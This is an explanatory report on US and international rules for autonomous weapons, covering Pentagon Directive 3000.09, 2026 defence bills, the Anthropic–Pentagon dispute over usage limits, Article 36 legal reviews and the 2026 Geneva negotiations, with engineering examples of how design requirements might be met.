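An American autonomous weapon that passes its tests still needs permission to enter service, under rules set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original in 2012, according to CNAS. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines, although most definitions of an autonomous weapon would include mines.

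### Design for "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People may exercise this judgment when they plan an attack, so the rule does not require anyone to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

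The rule on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

To obey this rule, a weapon has to detect that it is about to break a limit. Any computer can track a time limit with its clock, but tracking an area limit depends on navigation. Suppose that when an enemy jams satellite signals, a drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 50 kilometres, the drone could be a kilometre outside its search area while its software calculates that it is inside. Engineers could keep it a kilometre away from every boundary, but in an area ten kilometres square this would leave only 64 of the 100 square kilometres to search. A drone without a radio link cannot get input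 from an operator, so its designers can only make it end the engagement.

The directive sets no maximum for either the time limit or the area limit. A commander who intended a day-long search of a whole province could have a weapon built for that purpose, unless the reviewing officials refused.

The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk of hitting the wrong target, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Somebody in each programme therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, a choice similar to setting a classifier's threshold.

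### Senior review before development and before fielding

Most autonomous weapons that attack need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

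Before development, the officials examine the design and plans. They verify that the weapon can stay within its limits on time and area, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything other than the target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they require demonstrations that displays, training and doctrine support human judgment. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

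The first review comes fairly late to influence a weapon's design. It takes place before formal development, which in smaller programmes begins only after the preliminary design review. By then, engineers have usually settled the weapon's general layout. Officials can still refuse approval, but adding a radio to a munition designed without one costs more at that stage than it would have when the military wrote the requirement.

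A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Retraining a classifier on new pictures of the same tanks might not count, but adding lorries to the weapon's target list probably would. An American equivalent of the Russian Molniya would need both reviews when its software began to choose targets, even if the aircraft stayed the same. Calling the weapon a prototype would not avoid the second review, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding.

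### Exemptions and waivers: a ship's gun and a radar-hunting drone

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

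The supervised weapons in the second and third groups must also be for use against equipment rather than people.

Suppose the Navy wanted a new gun to defend its warships against missiles, and the Air Force wanted a drone like the Harpy to hunt enemy radars.

| What the directive asks | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Radar-hunting drone with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator select each target or specific group? | No | No, because a type of radar is not a specific group |
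| Can an operator stop an engagement? | Yes | No |
| Is the weapon for use against equipment? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it for defence against an urgent or massed attack? | Yes | No |
| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The gun would still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval, and the programme would have to document why it was exempt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants ordinary approvals for counter-drone weapons to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

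The defensive exemption is reasonable because a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a missile and few civilians are usually nearby. But a Patriot battery defending an air base would seem to qualify too, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on operators being able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In the second shooting, the tactical director had an abort command, but according to Hawley he did not know that his order had launched anything. A programme could document the abort command accurately and still miss that problem.

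The directive does not forbid the radar-hunting drone, but the drone would face tougher questions. The officials would have to be satisfied about where it could search, for how long, and how its users would account for a radar parked beside a school. Its designers could avoid senior review by adding a camera and a link so that an operator selected each radar, but they would lose that exemption if they kept an autonomous mode for when the link was jammed.

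Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover. The Navy, for example, would need approval to put its defensive gun on an uncrewed boat and send the boat to hunt for enemy vessels.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for design, testing and legal review. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

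### What outsiders know about the reviews

Little information about actual reviews is public. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

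This silence may mean that the services proposed only exempt weapons, that senior officials reviewed others in secret, or that programmes dropped ideas they expected officials to refuse. CNAS's account of LOCAAS shows that Pentagon leaders were wary of such weapons before the directive existed. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and each would imply something different about how strict the directive is.

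Secrecy also hides how officials interpret "appropriate". If they published a decision to approve a drone that searches for six hours and reject one that searches for twelve, engineers elsewhere could learn from it and critics could dispute it. Human Rights Watch also wanted the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these go to its defence committees, not to the public.

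### The argument over definitions in 2026

According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), a presidential memorandum issued by July 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline therefore fell in October at the latest. Tan wants the definitions updated, not replaced, and thinks the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has shown how little agreement there is on what an autonomous weapon is.

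The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the idea of selecting a target, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, finds no authoritative or universally accepted account of what that involves.

The directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and prioritise possible targets, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. Suppose software marks and ranks 40 vehicles, and an operator approves the first five in one minute. The operator has had an average of 12 seconds for each of those five and has never looked at the other 35. Formally, the operator selected the targets, so the weapon needs no senior review. The experiments on over-reliance give reason to doubt that the operator contributed much to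 the choice.

The directive treats a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that its seeker will find only the targets they selected, but it sets no minimum probability. In the earlier example of the anti-ship Tomahawk, the search circle contained an average of about half a bystander when the sighting was ten minutes old and about five when it was half an hour old. The missile could thus arguably be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in the next, with no change to its design.

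Senator Adam Schiff proposed a much wider definition in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. The "or" would prevent anyone from escaping the rules by arguing about who selected the target. But read literally, the definition would include a missile that homes in on a tank its gunner picked out, since the missile engages without further help. Rules strict enough for drones that find and attack targets by themselves would then also apply to missiles that armies have used for decades.

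Another 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress keeps the directive's phrase "select and engage". This wording seems the better starting point, but it needs an explanation of what operators must see and decide before their approval counts as selection. Without one, a programme can classify an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous just by adding an approval button.

### What the Senate committee's text would ask of engineers

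In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the language largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also takes substantial portions from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June.

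The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop these weapons. Its bill kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process, but added features that every covered weapon must have. The bill would also ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but only Congress could change these rules once they became law.

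Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon. For a ship's gun, this means a crew position and a display that someone can follow at the speed of the engagement. For a munition that flies beyond radio range, engineers might need to add a satellite link or a relay aircraft. If the eventual law counted planning before launch as supervision, they could leave the munition unchanged. The design requirements therefore depend heavily on the definition of "supervise", as they do on the definition of "select".

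There must also be a way to intervene in an attack or terminate it. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, its video arrives two seconds late, and its operator takes three seconds to react. The drone travels about 140 metres between an event and the arrival of the operator's stop command. If a jammer blocks the signal over the last 300 metres, nobody can stop the drone for the final 11 seconds, and the operator can act only on events that happened while it was at least 440 metres from the target.

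Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control. The need for this was clear when a drone boat capsized its towboat off California and the captain had no way to take control of the drone boat. A boat or a gun can have a physical switch that disconnects the autonomy software. Manual control is harder to provide on a missile, because nobody can fly it by hand without live video and flight controls that respond to a person. Engineers could add a command that makes the missile turn away and explode somewhere empty, but a lawyer might not accept that as manual control.

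Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data. At a minimum, the weapon would have to detect its own faults and report them in a way that a busy person would notice. On the *Gettysburg*, the new watch did not know that the identification equipment was broken. For a drone, useful data might include its position error, the state of its camera and the classifier's confidence. Every message uses bandwidth and may reveal the drone to the enemy, so the definition of "adequate" also needs to limit how much data the drone sends.

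The weapon must keep records of its target-selection data and logic. If its software follows written rules, it can record which rule applied. A neural network produces no readable reason for its choice, so engineers would have to save the picture, the scores, the threshold and the exact software version. Investigators could then rerun the same software on the same picture. Testers would also need a record of rejected objects to calculate an error rate.

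A munition usually destroys its memory when it hits something, so it would have to transmit the record first. A 30-kilobyte picture takes 2.4 seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour flies 67 metres in that time, and it may be flying through the jamming that made autonomy necessary.

The committee would also set up an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Engineers would need a common format so that a Navy gun's false track and an Army drone's false lock could appear in the same search. They would also have to define what counts as a near miss, such as an operator cancelling a lock on a friendly aircraft. Before 2003, stories of Patriot misidentifying friendly aircraft remained anecdotes, and a repository might have shown how common such errors were. To calculate a failure rate, however, units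 would also have to report how often they had used each weapon without trouble.

### Where the defence authorisation bill stands

The Senate committee's rules were not law in early December 2026. The committee had approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026), and the House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described Congress as still negotiating the final version. Negotiators could keep, weaken or drop the autonomous-weapons provisions.

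The Senate committee's draft would also create a military command for autonomous systems, which the Pentagon is already planning. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to their memo of 30 November, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. Support in Congress looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon could therefore expand its use of these weapons under the directive while the Senate's additional design rules remained a draft.

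### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

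A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The chapter describes a possible future and the official described the present, so both can be accurate. But older weapons such as Patriot and Aegis have modes in which they fire unless somebody stops them. The official's assurance is hard to reconcile with those modes unless "AI technologies" excludes such weapons. "Critical operational decisions" is also vague, because it could mean approving each target or only deciding to launch a weapon that will find its own targets. Neither the directive nor the doctrine, as Bloomberg described it, requires the Pentagon to keep a human in the loop.

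The move from initiating attacks to monitoring them matters more to designers than the official's wording. An operator who initiates an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, but one who monitors has to notice a mistake and act in time, so the display, the stop command and the link have to work every time. Outsiders cannot check how far the doctrine provides for this because the latest public version dates from 2018.

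### Anthropic and limits set by a supplier

The AI company Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

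In a public statement the day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it makes operational decisions.

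Both sides therefore claimed to oppose the same use for the time being, but disagreed about who should have the power to prohibit it. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows senior officials to approve a fully autonomous weapon. The limit would also have been set before the military received the software, and no commander could have lifted it.

Anthropic's position resembles that of an aircraft maker who states a wing's load limit. The maker knows the product's weaknesses, and a buyer who ignores the limit endangers other people. The Pentagon's test manual partly supports this argument, because it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature.

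The military can test an aircraft wing for itself, but a contract that restricts a model until it is reliable enough leaves the supplier to judge when that is. Commanders answer for an attack under the law, and voters can remove the government that set the policy, but neither commanders nor voters can remove a company's directors. If each supplier set different limits, a commander using software from five companies would have to plan around five contracts. Suppliers also have trouble enforcing their terms, since they may not be able to see what the military does on classified networks.

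A government can also go to a competitor. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. Its published terms prohibit using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive has no general requirement for a human in the loop, so these terms leave most of the decision to the government, and a revision of the directive could change what the contract allows.

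Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether a supplier may set such limits. If reliability is the real objection, the two sides could in principle agree on a failure rate that independent testers would have to demonstrate first. But the Pentagon's independent test office has about half the civilian posts it had in May 2025.

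## Legal reviews of new weapons and the Geneva negotiations

Anthropic tried to limit the military use of its software by contract. International law separately requires governments to check, before they field a new weapon, whether they could use it lawfully. States have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to every new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on states, not companies, so a state that buys a drone abroad must review it even if the maker's government has already done so. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require anyone to publish the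 result.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. The American directive requires legal reviews anyway. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said in Geneva in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. States outside the protocol still have a practical reason to check their weapons, because they are barred from using unlawful ones.

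The words "some or all circumstances" matter because few weapons are unlawful in every situation. A munition that searches for tanks might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town. A reviewer can therefore approve it with conditions. Mexico told the Geneva talks that reviews are needed to identify such conditions in advance, according to another United Nations transcript.

Because the article covers study and development, a state does not fully comply if its lawyers first see a weapon when it is finished. A late review is also less able to change the design. A note for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute event, listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and the machine will interact. Adding a radio link after the final trials would mean repeating them, so a lawyer who objects that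 nobody can recall a munition will probably settle for a smaller search area, which the commander then has to enforce.

### What a reviewer needs from developers

The reviewer needs a description of the intended use that is detailed enough to compare with the training data and the trials, such as "tanks in open country, by day, under jamming". "Ground targets" is too vague for this comparison.

The target profile must describe what the sensor looks for, not just the category it is supposed to represent. If the munition treats any hot, tracked vehicle longer than six metres as a tank, it may mistake a bulldozer for one. The reviewer also needs error rates for each environment, because a single average can hide poor performance in one of them.

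With those rates, the reviewer can write a condition that a commander can apply. Take the invented classifier from the discussion of Ukraine, which flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. Suppose the reviewer wants at least nine in ten flagged vehicles to be military. If M is the number of military vehicles in the area and C the number of civilian ones:

0.90M ÷ (0.90M + 0.02C) ≥ 0.9, so C ≤ 5M

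The area may therefore contain at most five civilian vehicles for every military one.

| | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Most civilian vehicles allowed per military vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 90% | 2% | 5.0 |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 60% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Familiar terrain, after retraining on camouflaged tanks | 95% | 4% | 2.6 |

The area in the earlier example had 20 civilian vehicles for every military one, so it would fail in every row. The law does not set a nine-in-ten standard, and no ratio could replace a judgment about a particular attack, since mistakenly hitting a full bus is worse than hitting a parked van. But a commander can check a traffic ratio against reconnaissance, and cannot do the same with a condition like "use with care near civilians".

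Developers should also disclose known failures and untested conditions. A reviewer who knew that Patriot could mistake a descending aircraft with a failed transmitter for a missile could have asked for another check before launch. Finally, the reviewer needs an update plan that states who may retrain the software, how often, and whether units in the field can do it.

A buyer may struggle to get all this from a foreign supplier. Türkiye said in Geneva that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Suppliers understandably want to protect their designs, but a buyer without the data has to rely on its own trials, which may not test for whatever the training images left out.

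### When a software update needs a new review

The American directive, one of the few published procedures, requires a substantially changed weapon to repeat its reviews, including the legal one. The expert group's draft of December 2025 has a similar test, under which states should review changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

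Whether a change is significant can depend on what the developer measures. In the last row of the table, the retrained classifier finds more tanks, and its overall accuracy among 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles falls only from 97.6 to 96 per cent. But it flags twice as many civilian vehicles, so the permitted ratio of civilian to military vehicles falls by almost half. A commander who kept using the old limit of five to one would be relying on a review of the earlier version.

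The word "significant" gives developers some room to avoid a review, but without a word like it, lawyers would have to review even corrections to a screen's colours. A sensible compromise would be to set limits in the first review. For example, any update that flags more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles would go back to the lawyers. Developers could then release routine fixes quickly, as long as testers had measured the rate again. This would not work for weapons that keep learning after activation.

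### Which legal judgments engineers can build in

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews summarises it. Engineers can help attackers comply with each rule.

| Rule | What engineers can build in | What depends on the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives | A profile that fits tanks and rejects buses | Whether the tank's crew are surrendering |
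| Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | A smaller warhead, or an estimate of its blast | Who is nearby, and how much the target matters that day |
| Precautions: do what is feasible to spare civilians | A stop command, or a rule to abort when smoke hides the target | Whether to wait, warn people or choose another weapon |

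Proportionality is the hardest of these to program. Destroying a tank that is about to shell a town is worth more to the attacker than destroying the same tank out of fuel in a ditch, but the two may look identical to a drone's camera. The commander therefore still has to judge proportionality before launch.

### When a developer could be liable

Nobody can prosecute a machine, so any criminal liability must fall on people. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that a court could hold developers as well as users responsible for war crimes. The clearest cases are when they intend the weapon to attack protected people or objects, or know that it will cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

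If an engineer deliberately adds ambulances to the target profile and records of the change survive, a prosecutor has good evidence of intent. A second engineer might know that the classifier flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain but leave this out of the report to the army, which then uses the weapon in such terrain and kills civilians. That engineer took a serious risk with other people's lives but did not want them dead, and Bo and colleagues note that lawyers dispute whether this kind of recklessness is enough for a war crime. A third engineer who never thought of testing the weapon there was at most careless, and a conviction for a war crime would be very unlikely.

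The second case is even harder because the engineer may have finished work five years before the attack, when there was no war and no way to know where the weapon would be used. To prove knowledge of excessive harm, a prosecutor would have to show that the engineer foresaw both the harm and how little military advantage the attack would bring. The engineer could reply that the army was supposed to test the weapon, that somebody else chose the threshold, or that a later update changed the software. If the engineer had falsified a test report, fraud might be much easier to prove.

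A developer might also be liable for taking part in someone else's crime. But if the commander reasonably trusted the report and had no unlawful intent, it may be hard to identify such a crime. Bo and colleagues find it unclear when the conduct of developers and buyers would count as participation. They also point out that international law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack and does not make it a crime to neglect precautions.

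Investigators may be able to use digital logs to trace a decision to the person who made it, but they may find no explanation of why a neural network selected a target. The unencrypted target list from Zaporizhzhia is evidence of what the software was designed to attack, but it does not show who compiled the list or what they knew.

State responsibility avoids some of these problems. A state is responsible for any breach of the law of war by its armed forces or other agents, even if the breach is not a crime. An injured state therefore does not have to identify which engineer was at fault. If a party to Additional Protocol I fields a weapon without a legal review, it has breached Article 36 even if the weapon never malfunctions.

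Whether an unintended attack broke the law is still hard to establish, because the law does not forbid every mistake. States may also settle before a court decides. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, which ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice without a ruling on whether the attack was lawful. Compensation may matter more to families than a ruling, but without one, other navies have no guidance from the case on what the law required.

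### What the expert group's text asks of designers, testers and trainers

The expert group in Geneva met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS rolling text, contains detailed measures, but negotiators changed some of them before adoption.

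| Stage | What states should do under the December 2025 draft | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements | The maximum for each |
| Design | Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person | What counts as significant |
| Design | Make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself | Whether anyone must be able to stop a particular attack |
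| Design | Provide understandable displays, and reduce bias in data and over-reliance by users | How to measure success |
| Testing | Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations of its use | The number of trials and the acceptable failure rate |
| Training | Teach commanders and operators what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected conditions | The length and standard of the training |

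The draft weakens its deactivation measure by joining the options with "and/or", which lets a weapon comply by meeting only one of them. The Harpy would seem to comply because it destroys itself if it finds no radar, even though nobody can recall it. The measure would reduce the danger from unused warheads, but it would not ensure that anyone could stop a dive at the wrong target.

How binding the measures are depends partly on whether the text says "should" or "must". The December draft mostly used "should", including for legal reviews. According to Türkiye, the paragraph on reviews used "must" by the last day of the talks, but this only reflected obligations states already had. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked for the whole section to become the basis of legal rules.

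In January, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported complaints that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The July draft included all three and added explainability. Traceability would push engineers to keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct an attack. Explainability could be much harder to achieve with a neural network, depending on how much explanation states demanded.

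The text has a broad scope. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the group that coverage depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose or primary function. On this reading, the text would cover Patriot even when a crew ran it in semi-automatic mode, because it also has an automatic one. It would also cover a self-targeting drone whose maker advertised it as a guided one and left the self-targeting function switched off.

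### What the Red Cross would add

In August 2026 the ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but it wanted two further rules.

The first rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any such weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, and any whose target profile represents people. It would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even with soldiers inside, because the profile describes the tank. A drone with "infantry" on its list of targets would be banned.

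The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of legal violations. The law protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and it forbids giving "no quarter", or refusing to take survivors. A classifier trained on uniforms would recognise a soldier well enough but might not detect that he had raised his hands to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

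An army defending an evacuated stretch of front could object that there are no civilians there to protect and that its drones would save its own soldiers. This objection is partly right, since one of the three risks is nearly absent. But it does not address the wounded man in the trench, and an army that bought the drones for an evacuated front might later use them in a village.

The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, use or the purpose an enemy has for them. A bridge may become a target because of where it stands, and a school because soldiers sleep in it. These facts can change after launch, but the military nature of a warship does not.

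This rule would have excluded the target list at Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. It would also have a real military drawback. An army that moved its ammunition in ordinary civilian lorries could keep them off every autonomous weapon's target list, although the enemy could still attack them with piloted drones. The rule would not remove all risk, since a weapon could still attack a tank whose crew had surrendered.

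The ICRC says that earlier drafts contained this restriction. The December version told states to restrict use to "military objects", but the restriction had been removed by July. The ICRC and the expert group therefore agreed on much of the engineering, testing and training, and disagreed mainly over which targets should be off limits however well a weapon is engineered.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

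The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which attracted little support.

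Support for negotiations had grown by 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention, just over half, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, though states outside the convention could also vote.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at the November conference. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final session ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer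 Robots'* (2026).

Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. As a compromise, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form and that a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.

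### For and against a treaty

At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria called for one clear set of rules because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine existing law. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the expert group's text at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. It argued that another round of discussion without the aim of a treaty would not resolve the remaining disputes.

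Russia told the same meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and thinks each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye also opposed using the text as a step towards a treaty, and did not want "control and human judgment" to mean constant direct control. According to CNA's report, the United States wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

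Russia's first argument is stronger against some proposals than others. A treaty that only repeated existing law would add little, though a law-abiding state would also give up little by signing it. The ban on targeting people and the limit to objects that are military by nature would go beyond existing law, and states that expect to gain from such weapons have a reason to resist both restrictions. Whether autonomous weapons will reduce harm, as Russia hopes, depends on their error rates, which nobody has published for self-targeting drones in combat.

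Letting each state define human control would allow armies to adapt it to different weapons, such as a ship's gun or a drone, but a state could then call almost any arrangement control. Austria's complaint about national approaches is persuasive because engineers would have no common standard to build to. Common wording might not settle much, however, because states could still disagree about what "significant" or "in a timely manner" requires.

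Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would avoid the veto and could probably agree on stricter rules, but Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and the states that most want these weapons might not take part. A protocol to the convention would not bind those states either unless they chose to join it.
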